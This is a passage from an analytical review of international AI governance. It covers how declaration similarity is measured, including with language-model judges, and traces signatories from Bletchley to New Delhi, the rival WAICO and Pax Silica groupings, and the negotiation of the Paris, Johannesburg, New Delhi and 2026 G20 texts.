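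Their example of transparency is weaker still. ASEAN's guidance says people should know when AI plays a part in a decision, while APEC's passage says policymakers should think carefully about where AI-assisted decisions are appropriate. A rejected loan applicant would find out that an algorithm was involved only under the ASEAN guidance.

In a separate article on the 71 G20 documents, *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, Turobov (2025) reports that the language of competition, race and rivalry never appears in their discussion of AI governance. He interprets this as a deliberate effort to keep AI separate from other conflicts. That is possible, but G20 texts need the consent of both the United States and China, and neither would accept a text that called it a rival. The words would therefore be missing whether or not the two countries were cooperating. He also found that the documents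 barely address who owns AI systems, who profits from them and how much market power they bring, all subjects on which members' interests diverge.

By July 2026 the project had reached 1,041 documents, including some from the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and NATO. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) makes two doubtful claims: that these bodies arrived at similar priorities because they face similar problems, not because they negotiated, and that such agreement can survive a change of government.

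The bodies are not independent. The United States belongs to NATO, the OECD, APEC and the G20, and Indonesia belongs to ASEAN, APEC and the G20. Turobov himself describes how the OECD's principles became a baseline that the G20 endorsed. He also names climate as a subject on which cooperation should persist even where governments dismiss climate science. Two months later, the G20's ministers agreed on AI texts that do not mention climate. This is evidence against his claim, though it comes from only one meeting under one host.

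### Five language models as judges

Coding by hand is slow, and governments publish new AI texts every month. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) tested whether language models could compare documents instead. All three researchers work at the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, and they used its list of 15 kinds of safety activity, which draws on the Seoul Declaration and the G7's Hiroshima Process.

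ChatGPT-5.2 first extracted the activities in each document and assigned each activity to a heading on the list. The researchers kept these results fixed while five other models, including Mistral Large 3 and gpt-oss-120b, compared the documents in pairs. Under each heading, a model summarised both documents, described how they differed and scored their similarity from 0 ("mostly different") to 5 ("nearly identical"). The score was 0 if either document had nothing under that heading.

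Average scores were comparatively high for international coordination and safety science (research on how to evaluate AI systems), but low for content provenance (watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated material). The low provenance scores cannot be fully explained by one document not mentioning the topic, because every model would then have given a 0, and the models disagreed strongly. Some models, Nemotron more than most, generally differed from the rest, so the researchers advise against relying on a single model.

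The choice of documents limits what the scores mean. All nine comparisons were between the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute and another document, such as ASEAN's guide to AI ethics, South Korea's AI law or a French strategic review. None of these nine other documents was a summit declaration. The averages measure how closely they resemble one British research plan, not how closely they resemble each other. A high score for safety science is also less surprising because every comparison included a plan for safety research.

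Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the nine pairs, which compared the British agenda with a 2023 White House order on safe and trustworthy AI and with *America's Action Plan* of 2025. Their median score for safety science was 2 ("limited" consistency) for both pairs. For international coordination, it was 1 for the order and 4 for the plan. On average, the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on a six-level scale, where two points separate limited overlap from broad agreement. Semitsu and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for drafts that a person then checks.

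The experts' median scores, averaged over the 15 headings, are 1.7 for the 2023 order and 2.6 for the 2025 plan. The British safety agenda therefore came out closer to the 2025 plan, even though the administration behind that plan had revoked the 2023 order. This may be because the scale compares lists of activities and leaves out why a government wants them. The experts also worked from activities that ChatGPT-5.2 had extracted, so neither they nor the five models could have corrected for any passage it missed.

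### Why a high score can overstate agreement

None of the studies from Golpayegani to Semitsu coded an AI summit declaration or a BRICS statement, so their scores do not directly measure agreement in those texts. Researchers have compared individual texts of this kind. For example, *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, by Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa, compares the BRICS statement with one from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. But a comparison of two texts cannot show how common a principle is.

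The results also depend on what counts as a document and whether documents are pooled. The Cambridge collection of 327 includes press releases, which an organisation's staff can publish without member states agreeing to each sentence. The Bletchley Declaration contains "risk" and its variants 18 times, but Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page on a personal website, gives 57 for the Bletchley summit because it counts across several outcome documents. Both counts fall from Bletchley to New Delhi, but at different rates.

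Sorting documents by issuer can also mislead in the other direction, since states adopt texts that others wrote. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay among the non-members that adhere to the OECD's principles. A survey that classified these principles as a rich-country text would omit those countries' support.

The results also depend on the coder's judgement. A broad code matches almost every document. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), "Ethical AI Use" appears in 68 of 74 national strategies, but almost any government would probably endorse ethical use. Marking a principle as present also doesn't show whether a document gives it a whole chapter or a single word. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined 684 American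 federal documents and found that most of those that mention a sector or a type of risk give only limited detail about it.

The same problem arises with gender equality in international texts. In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) found one mention of gender in the OECD's recommendation, in a clause on reducing inequalities. UNESCO's recommendation has a policy area on gender, with measures against biased data and support for women in AI research and business. A coder who checks only whether gender appears would code the two texts the same way.

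Translation can create matches that are not in the original texts. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The choice between these words in English was one of the main differences between Bletchley and New Delhi, and a coder working from Chinese versions could easily miss it. Semitsu's team wrote its prompts, headings and outputs in Japanese and did not test whether another language would have changed the scores.

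Governments also copy from each other. Cupać notes that the G20 copied the five principles in its 2019 annex from the OECD's. A count includes them twice, although one group of officials drafted them. In the invented example, suppose Declaration B took five of the eight shared concepts from Declaration A. If those five are excluded, A has five concepts and B has seven, with three in common, and the overlap falls from 0.57 to 3/9, or 0.33.

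Whether a researcher should remove copied passages depends on the research question. Copying is poor evidence that two groups of states reached the same view independently, but it can be good evidence that one group accepts the other's view. For example, China and Russia are not OECD members, and they first formally supported the OECD's principles through the G20.

### Why a low score can understate it

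Two governments can want the same thing but use different words for it. In the invented example, suppose A's list includes "privacy" and B's includes "data protection", and the coder first treated these as separate concepts. If the coder then decides they are the same, the declarations share nine of 13 concepts, and the overlap rises from 0.57 to 0.69 without any change to either text.

Coders often have to decide whether different wordings express the same principle. BRICS leaders wrote of "fundamental rights" where the Seoul Declaration has "human rights". A keyword search would count this as a difference, but a lawyer might count it as a match, or might first want to know which rights each group meant. Cupać found that the G7's Hiroshima texts do not mention gender, but she argues that their general provisions on risk could still cover harm to women. Coders must judge how far to take such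 readings, because almost all declarations will appear to agree if every general provision is taken to cover every specific harm.

Software that compares meanings can help when declarations use different vocabulary. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers even when they share no words. A program then calculates how close two passages' lists are. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used this method to compare AI policies with a set of governance topics, and most scores fell between 40 and 65 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. A policy on building security into AI systems scored 64 against cybersecurity provisions, the closest topic, and 55 against human oversight and accountability, a different subject. The paper acknowledges that such models can compress scores into the middle of the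 range. Two declarations with a score of 55 might therefore agree in different words or merely be about the same technology.

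## Who signs which declaration

A similarity score does not reflect who endorsed the texts. Two declarations can share most of their principles but few of their signatories, or the reverse. Evidence on whether participation is converging has to come from the lists of endorsers.

### Seven instruments and 193 states

The first broad count appeared in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body, a group of experts serving in a personal capacity, chose seven AI initiatives that cross regional lines and checked which UN member states were party to each:

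- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI Principles (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024)

A state counted as a "party" only if it had endorsed the text itself; membership in the European Union or the African Union was not enough. The exception was the convention, for which the experts counted seats in the drafting group.

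| Instruments a state was party to | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 118 |

The seven states in the first column are the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). No other state could have scored seven, since one of the instruments was open only to G7 members. Every G7 member had also joined the other six instruments. China was party to two, the G20 principles and Bletchley.

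Of the 118 states party to none of the instruments, 48 were in Africa, 44 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one, Belarus, in Europe. A slide version of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* reports that nine of the 118 ranked among the top 60 AI nations. If all 60 are UN members, 51 of them (85%) were party to at least one instrument, compared with 24 of the other 133 members (18%). Participation in 2024 was therefore closely related to technological capacity, though wealth and old alliances are correlated with capacity and could explain much of the pattern.

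The choice of instruments also shaped the result. Five of the seven came from bodies with limited membership, and the other two came from summits whose hosts had each invited fewer than 30 governments. The experts left out regional texts, so a Latin American state that had joined the Santiago Declaration could still score zero. They also left out UNESCO's recommendation and the two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, which cover nearly every state. The experts disclosed these exclusions, but their report also recommended new UN institutions, and leaving out UN texts strengthened the case for them.

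The argument for wider membership doesn't depend on the exact number. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI accepted that small groups make sense while governments are still experimenting. But it objected that such groups can later defeat their own purposes, because compatible rules and global AI safety both require the cooperation of states outside the group.

### The summit lists from Bletchley to New Delhi

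Signatory lists have grown considerably since 2024, but press totals are unreliable because they mix states with organisations. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces an early list for the Paris statement with 73 entries, including the AI company Hugging Face, a Paris university and Estonia twice. The copy of the statement on the Canadian prime minister's website lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission.

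The New Delhi declaration's total rose from 88 to 92 because four states joined late. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala did so within three days of the first count, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Two of the 92 names on the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs are organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN fund). That leaves 90 states, a little under half of the UN's membership.

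| Text | States | States outside the EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 (29 since October 2024) | 22 (23) | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 | 7 | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | 22 | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | 31 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | 63 | Yes | Yes |

The number of endorsing states doubled between Bletchley and Paris, but EU countries accounted for 21 of the increase of 30, and the EU itself had already endorsed the Bletchley text. The column without EU members shows a rise only from 22 to 31. That number then doubled at New Delhi, where most of the new endorsers were developing countries.

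Membership also changed in ways that the totals don't show. Between Bletchley and Seoul, Brazil, China and Ireland dropped out, and Mexico and New Zealand joined. New Zealand also joined the Bletchley declaration five months after Seoul, according to the UK government. Seven Paris endorsers did not endorse the New Delhi text: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Türkiye, which was at Bletchley and Seoul, endorsed neither of the later texts.

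Only 19 states have endorsed all four wide summit texts (Bletchley, the Seoul ministers' statement, Paris and New Delhi), counting New Zealand's late signature. Most are middle powers or rich allies of the United States, such as France, Japan, South Korea and India, but Kenya and Rwanda also endorsed all four. Neither leading AI state did, because China did not endorse the Seoul statement and the United States did not endorse the Paris text. The most consistent signatories thus depend on other countries for frontier models or chips.

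### What became of the 118

The advisory body's chart gives totals by region, and the membership lists of the seven initiatives reproduce those totals exactly, which identifies the 118. Comparing them with the later summit lists gives the position after New Delhi:

| UN regional group | States | Party to none in 2024 | Still none after Paris and New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0 |
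| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 18 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 29 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 39 |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 87 |

Of the 118 states, 31 have since endorsed a declaration of this kind. Twenty-nine of them, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Nepal, Tanzania and Uzbekistan, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The other two, Djibouti and Thailand, endorsed only the Paris statement. The increase was largest in Asia, perhaps because India is a neighbour and invited many states. In Africa, 39 of 54 states have still not endorsed one, although two consecutive summits made access for developing countries a main theme.

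Most of the 31 have endorsed no such text except the New Delhi Declaration. They have endorsed its language on affordable access and energy-efficient systems, but not Bletchley's warnings about frontier models, the OECD's principles or the Seoul ministers' passages on testing. Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Morocco are on both the Paris and New Delhi lists. A state that scored zero in 2024 and one in 2026 has begun to take part, but it has not accepted most of what earlier participants agreed.

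### The General Assembly and military AI

No state is outside if adopting a text by consensus counts as joining it. The General Assembly adopted its two AI resolutions of 2024 and the Global Digital Compact this way. The advisory body wrote that members had adopted the first resolution "unanimously", which is somewhat too strong, since consensus means only that no member objected, including the 87 states in the last column.

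Consensus has been harder to keep on military subjects and on decisions with direct consequences. Resolution 79/239 of December 2024, on AI in the military domain, passed by a large majority, but Russia and North Korea voted against it. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the scientific panel, which the Assembly had created without a vote six months earlier.

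The United States and China both supported the call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states endorsed the text of the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the outcome, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Two weeks later both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Participation was shrinking on military AI when it was at its widest on civil AI, so a trend in one subject can't be assumed to hold for the other.

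### Two groupings in 2026

In 2026, the two leading AI states gathered rival groups. China's is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose 29 founders signed its agreement on 16 July. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it will be an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Laos and Venezuela (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Ten of the founders are African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

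Fudan University (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, raising the total from 29 to at least 36.

The American-led grouping, Pax Silica, started smaller. According to ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, seven countries signed its declaration on supply chains in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India joined on the sidelines of its own AI summit, Fortune (2026) reports. Tanner and colleagues list ten more partners that joined in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24 signatories, and ITIF counted 25 by August. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, so some totals include it.

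A second American text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, has wider support. Its 35 signatories include Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Signatories agreed, among other things, to explore joint exports of AI technology and expand access to compute. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The opening wording is milder in the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, where signatories express a "desire to pursue an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation".

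The two sides have similar numbers of signatures, with 36 on WAICO's founding agreement and 35 on the American texts. But the WAICO agreement creates an organisation with a headquarters and members, while both American texts are non-binding, so signing it is probably a larger step for a government. How large will depend on what the organisation requires of its members.

At least one state, Kazakhstan, belongs to both groupings. It joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) confirms. Kazakhstan had been one of the 118 states party to nothing in 2024, and it endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts before joining either grouping. Evidently neither Washington nor Beijing required exclusive membership, at least from Kazakhstan.

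Older groupings don't predict the new ones well. Within BRICS, Brazil, Russia, Indonesia and Iran signed China's agreement, while India joined Pax Silica. Canada, which was party to all seven instruments in the 2024 count, is outside Pax Silica, as is Mexico. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism of the initiative for leaving them out, though he considers the initiative well placed.

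Members of both groupings endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. They include 15 of the 18 Pax Silica members already named (the seven founders, India and the ten that joined in June) and nine of 18 WAICO signatories: China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Serbia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Iran and Tanzania. The other WAICO signatories, such as Pakistan and Vietnam, have endorsed none of the summit texts. At least 12 of the 87 states that have endorsed none of the declarations have already signed up to one of the two groupings, eight with China and four with the United States.

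Interpretations differ on whether WAICO competes with the UN or complements it. On one reading, China wants to set standards and create dependence before the UN process produces anything binding, and the absence of major Western democracies is deliberate. On the other, the organisation's plans for training and compute closely match a fund that the UN Secretary-General has proposed, and the two could merge their work. Graylin, in his section of the collection by Graylin and colleagues, thinks the first reading is right about China's intent and the second about the substance. The membership list doesn't show which reading is right, because governments would have signed whether they wanted free training places or a counterweight to the United States.

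### Whether wide support means weak content

As the number of states signing the summit declarations rose from 28 to 58 and then 90, mentions of risk fell to zero and the verbs became weaker. At first sight, this fits the suspicion that governments use vague language to get more signatures.

Seoul is a difficult case because the statement from 27 countries' ministers, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces, is more demanding on safety than the declaration from ten countries' leaders. The ministers' statement uses "risk" more than 20 times, compared with five in the leaders' declaration, and covers chemical and biological weapons and the thresholds at which risks become severe. It omits the leaders' phrase about "democratic values", which might have been awkward for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The larger group thus accepted more detail about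 danger but less about political systems, so whether its text is weaker depends on which part one compares.

The 2021 UNESCO recommendation is another exception. It has whole policy areas on subjects that shorter declarations barely mention, and the body that adopted it includes nearly all states.

Invitations also complicate the comparison. Bletchley had 28 state endorsers because the British government brought together a small group, and 26 of those 28 later endorsed New Delhi too. Most of the other 64 New Delhi states had no part in the Bletchley meeting, so their absence from its list does not mean they refused to endorse it. The UK did allow later endorsements, and New Zealand added its own, but the official page, last updated in February 2025, records no others. New Delhi gained four late endorsers, three of them within days. This is slight evidence that the New Delhi text was easier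 to accept, although India may have tried harder to recruit endorsers.

There is also the possibility that New Delhi attracted more states because it was about something they wanted. A government without frontier laboratories has little to do under a text on testing frontier models, but it has an interest in affordable compute. The lists can't separate a text that is popular because it is weak from one that is popular because it is relevant, and New Delhi may well be both. With five summit texts, written by different hosts for different audiences, the pattern is suggestive and no more. (Theorists of international cooperation have a long-running argument about breadth and depth, but they have more treaties to work with.)

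### What a list of names leaves out

Signatory lists count every state equally, whatever its weight in AI. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel put the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. If the shares were similar a year or two earlier, the ten states in the Seoul leaders' declaration, which included the United States, had about three quarters or more of that computing power. The 58 states in the Paris statement, which did not include the United States, had about a quarter or less. The number of states is the better measure for a text about how many countries can use AI, but whether the United States signs matters much more for a text about what frontier developers should do.

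A list of signatories also does not show how much effort went into each signature. EU governments approved the Union's endorsement of the Paris statement by written procedure, which opened on 5 February 2025 and closed the following evening, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). All delegations voted in favour. Other governments may have debated the text in cabinet or left the decision to the official attending the summit. The UK government page for the Bletchley Declaration does not present the countries as signatories, but lists them under the heading "The countries represented were".

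A missing signature is no easier to interpret. Nigeria was at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris and helped found the public-interest AI platform launched in Paris, but it is not on the New Delhi list. It may have objected to the text, sent nobody with authority to endorse it, or missed the deadline. The United States chose not to sign in Paris, but the same administration endorsed the New Delhi text a year later. Even when a country has signed every declaration, its signatures can therefore reflect the views of different governments, or of one government that liked a later text better.

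## How the wording was negotiated

Governments settle most of a declaration's wording in private, so the final text rarely shows what each one conceded. Four negotiations between February 2025 and September 2026 left more evidence than usual, including a draft circulated among EU governments, an American diplomatic note, ministers' answers in parliament and accounts by people who attended.

### Paris, February 2025: two refusals

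The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the texts of the first two AI summits but refused to sign the one France drafted for the third, apparently for what Law Gazette called "contrary reasons".

The British government immediately said that it "agreed with much" of the declaration, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But a spokesperson said the text did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The prime minister's office added that it did not reflect British positions on "opportunity and security", and insisted that the decision not to sign was not about the United States, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*.

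Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Hansard's *AI* (2025) records that Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords in April which words ministers had wanted removed, and that Lord Vallance offered to write to her with the details. When another peer raised the matter in July, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated the two points from February almost word for word. Both points were complaints about things the text left out, so there may have been no words to remove.

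But a year later the UK endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has no passage on national security and is vaguer about global governance than the Paris text. If those gaps were reason enough to refuse in 2025, the UK should have refused again in 2026. The government may have come to expect less of the summits by then, or it may have had reasons for refusing in Paris beyond the ones it stated.

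The United States gave no official reasons, Law Gazette reports. The closest thing to an explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to BusinessCloud, and that countries that take cheap technology from authoritarian states are chaining themselves to a master, according to DW. Neither remark is about the statement's wording.

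Second-hand reports are more specific. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* mentions American concern over the words "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, cites a report by The Times that the Americans had stipulated that the statement must not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement does not mention existential risk, but it discusses AI's energy use and cites UN resolutions among its foundations. If the report is right, France met one of the three demands, perhaps without having to concede anything.

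One sentence quoted by Computer Weekly could put off both the American and British governments. In it, signatories underlined the need for a "global reflection" on subjects that included safety, human rights law, gender equality and linguistic diversity. The list contained values that the Trump administration was fighting at home, and "reflection" lacked the practical clarity the British wanted. Cutting the list might have pleased the Americans, but it would have made the text even less clear for the British.

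India co-chaired the summit with France and was to host the next one, so it was always likely to sign. China's acceptance is harder to explain. The statement put access for developing countries first, which suited a government that presents itself as their advocate, and it gave the UN a role without requiring China to change anything. This is an inference from the text, and Beijing may have had other motives, such as wanting to sign something that Washington had refused. France got 58 states to sign, but not the United States, which has the most frontier laboratories. The United States remained free to set its own policy, and later hosts learned which kinds of wording might lead it to refuse.

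### Johannesburg, November 2025: consensus without the United States

Nine months later, the United States tried to prevent a G20 declaration, which needs consensus, by staying away. On 15 November 2025, a week before the leaders' summit in Johannesburg, it sent South Africa a diplomatic note opposing any outcome document presented as a consensus "without US agreement" (TimesLIVE, 2025). It would accept only a chair's statement, in which the host describes in its own name what members agreed on and where they differed. The news agency AFP also saw the note (New Vision, 2025), so the evidence for its wording is stronger than most of the evidence about these talks.

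The dispute was over whether consensus required the agreement of all members or only of those present. South Africa took the second view and wrote it into the declaration's opening words, "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg". Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues (2026), in *South Africa's G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World*, describe this phrase as the way around the American absence. They work for a South African think tank that sat in on the negotiations as an official partner of the host's team, so they know the process well but are not neutral. They report that the last round of talks ran to 23 additional hours.

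Argentina was the other obstacle because its government opposed passages on gender equality and the UN's development goals, and a single objection would have broken the consensus. South Africa therefore had leaders adopt the declaration at the start of the summit instead of the end, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *On paper, it was Africa's G20*. Argentina objected only after the adoption. Dawn reports that a South African spokesperson then said the text "can't be renegotiated", while a White House official called the process "shameful".

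Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, instead accuses South Africa of blocking contributions from the United States and other countries and of ignoring good-faith efforts to negotiate. Both accounts could be partly true, because American officials took part in some working groups during the year before the United States boycotted the final talks.

In the declaration's four paragraphs on AI, the G20 leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles and listed subjects that "must be addressed", including human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight, but did not say who should address them. The sentence listing these subjects closely follows one that the G20, including the United States, adopted in New Delhi in 2023. Negotiators often reuse old wording to avoid a new argument.

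The newer material was about Africa. Leaders welcomed an AI for Africa Initiative as a voluntary platform, encouraged access to computing power in African countries, and supported "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities". They also noted a UNESCO facility that helps governments write AI policy. Money and equipment were to come through "voluntary contributions".

Ramburuth and colleagues welcome the recognition of the UN's role but think the words "alongside other relevant existing fora" weaken it. They also point out that the text omits wording from the 2024 Rio declaration on closing the digital divide and including workers. South Africa thus got a declaration that the United States had tried to stop, but the declaration did not contain South Africa's full programme on AI. South Africa also had no way to carry the programme forward, because the presidency of the G20 passed to Washington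 days later.

### New Delhi, February 2026: a text settled early

On 10 February 2026, about a week before the New Delhi summit, EU officials sent national delegations a "revised" text, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Comparing it with the declaration that India released on 21 February shows how little the last days of diplomacy changed the passages most open to dispute:

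| | Draft of 10 February | Final declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing countries | Placeholders: A, B and C | 88 names at first, later 92 |
| The one "we will" | "Work to fostering shared understanding" | "Work to foster shared understanding" |
| Uses of "voluntary" | 10 | 10 |
| Uses of "take note" | 6 | 6 |
| Uses of "we recognise" | 6 | 6 |
| National sovereignty | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" | The same |
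| Security | Deepening understanding of its "potential" aspects "remains important" | The same |
| Safety, risk and human rights | Absent | Absent |

India added the names and someone corrected the grammar. Nobody cut or softened anything in these passages after 10 February. The comparison covers the disputed passages, not every sentence, so small edits elsewhere are possible. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) quotes two other sentences from the final text, on wide-scale adoption and on trustworthy AI, and both match the draft.

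Any real softening must therefore have happened earlier. The cover is marked "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, and only that version could show whether India began with a stronger passage on risk. The sentence on security resembles a stronger one from Bletchley, but it was already weak by 10 February. Fortune reports that people expected the declaration on a Friday and that it came out late on Saturday. Because the wording changed so little, the delay may have been about who would endorse the declaration.

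The American endorsement surprised many people. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told governments that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings suggests that the words "voluntary" and "non-binding" reconcile the endorsement with his statement, and that Washington may be open to cooperation that involves no binding rules or new governing bodies. The draft supports this reading. Its platforms, networks and guidelines have no authority over any government, and it does not mention the UN. Of the four words that reportedly bothered the Americans in Paris, "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable" are missing, and "open" appears only in "open-source".

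China could accept the same text for different reasons. States recognised the importance of access to AI resources for "all countries", which Beijing could quote against American limits on chip exports. In the next paragraph, they took note of a charter to promote such access "while respecting national laws", which Washington could cite in defence of those limits because export controls are national laws. Neither government had to give up its position on chips, the question that divides them most. Fortune notes that the declaration also avoided the concentration of computing power and know-how in a handful of economies and companies. A sentence on that subject would have been aimed at the United States and China, the two states whose endorsement India most needed.

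India gained the most, since it hosted the first summit since Bletchley to produce a text that both leading AI states endorsed. The United States gained an audience for its offer of American chips and models as a route to "AI sovereignty". Advocates of safety rules lost out. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told Fortune that people in the corridors discussed risks from child safety to loss of control, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome".

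### Chapel Hill, September 2026: a demand that left no clause

Stan reports that the United States went into the G20's innovation meeting wanting members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, while Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The ministers' final texts contain no clause on new bodies. Only the drafts could show whether American negotiators dropped the demand, traded it for something else, or never put it in writing.

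The EU negotiated under some pressure. According to Bloomberg's report in Business Standard, Washington had been using tariffs and other measures to push for looser European digital rules. In June it also temporarily barred foreigners, including Europeans, from using two of Anthropic's most capable models. After the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, said it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries". She did not say what the EU had asked for.

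The compromise is easiest to see in the opening paragraph of the ministerial statement. There, the G20 ministers supported "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" to the deployment of technology. "Sector-specific" describes what Washington wanted, and "risk-based" describes the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for more dangerous uses. The sentence then continues with a row of conditions:

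- "where appropriate", so no member has to use the approach everywhere;
- "taking into account national circumstances and different levels of development", so members with fewer resources can do less;
- "consistent with applicable legal frameworks", so the AI Act and Chinese content rules both stand;
- "with respect for fundamental freedoms", which probably reassured Europe and Canada.

The phrase "different levels of development" excuses poorer members from keeping pace but does not require richer ones to help them. Elsewhere in the statement, ministers encouraged capacity-building for developing countries only in intellectual property administration. They did not repeat the Johannesburg passage on computing power for Africa.

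Members could also read the call to "preserve national sovereignty" in opposite ways. It fit Washington's refusal of global governance, but a European regulator could cite it to defend rules for American companies, and China could use it to defend control over chatbot output. The ministers also aimed to build "sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the Carolina Principles, which left each government free to consider a principle and then decide against it.

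The United States secured a text that favours existing law and leaves out the UN and the environment. The EU kept its AI Act and its freedom to create more regulators. The United States got less than it had sought before the meeting, but more than it had achieved in Paris.

### Did all 20 members agree?

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said "We had all 20 countries agree" (IANS, 2026), and press reports repeated the claim. But the G20 has 21 members: 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, which joined in 2023. The United States had shut out one of the 19 countries, South Africa.

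South Africa's exclusion from G20 meetings began with a planning meeting on 30 November 2025, the day before the American presidency started. Zane Dangor, the head of South Africa's foreign ministry, called the exclusion a breach of protocol because a host invites guests, whereas South Africa is a member, according to EWN's *DIRCO considers SA's non-invitation to first G20 sherpas' meeting* (2025). ANI's *US Holds First G20 Sherpa Meeting Without South Africa* (2025) lists the members that sent officials to a further meeting in Washington on 15 and 16 December, and only South Africa is missing. Bizcommunity's *G20 rift widens as South Africa excluded from key finance discussions* (2026) reports that South Africa's finance minister said in April 2026 that the Americans had not accredited his country for the finance talks. The list for the December 2026 leaders' summit also omits South Africa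 and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026).

None of these reports is about Chapel Hill itself. But Vanguard's *South Africa will 'take a break' from G20 after US ban* (2025) reports that South Africa had announced it would sit out the whole year and return under the British presidency, so it was almost certainly absent. Without it the group has 20 members, of which 18 are countries. Lutnick's number may therefore be right for the members that took part, but "all 20 countries" is wrong. The ministers were more careful, writing as "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", and the British government's page for the G20 statement likewise attributes it to the ministers "who met in North Carolina".

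South Africa had used nearly the same phrase ten months earlier to work around the American absence. The United States argued then that consensus required every member, yet in 2026 it announced a consensus without South Africa. The American claim is the weaker of the two, because the United States chose to stay away from Johannesburg, whereas South Africa was not invited in 2026.

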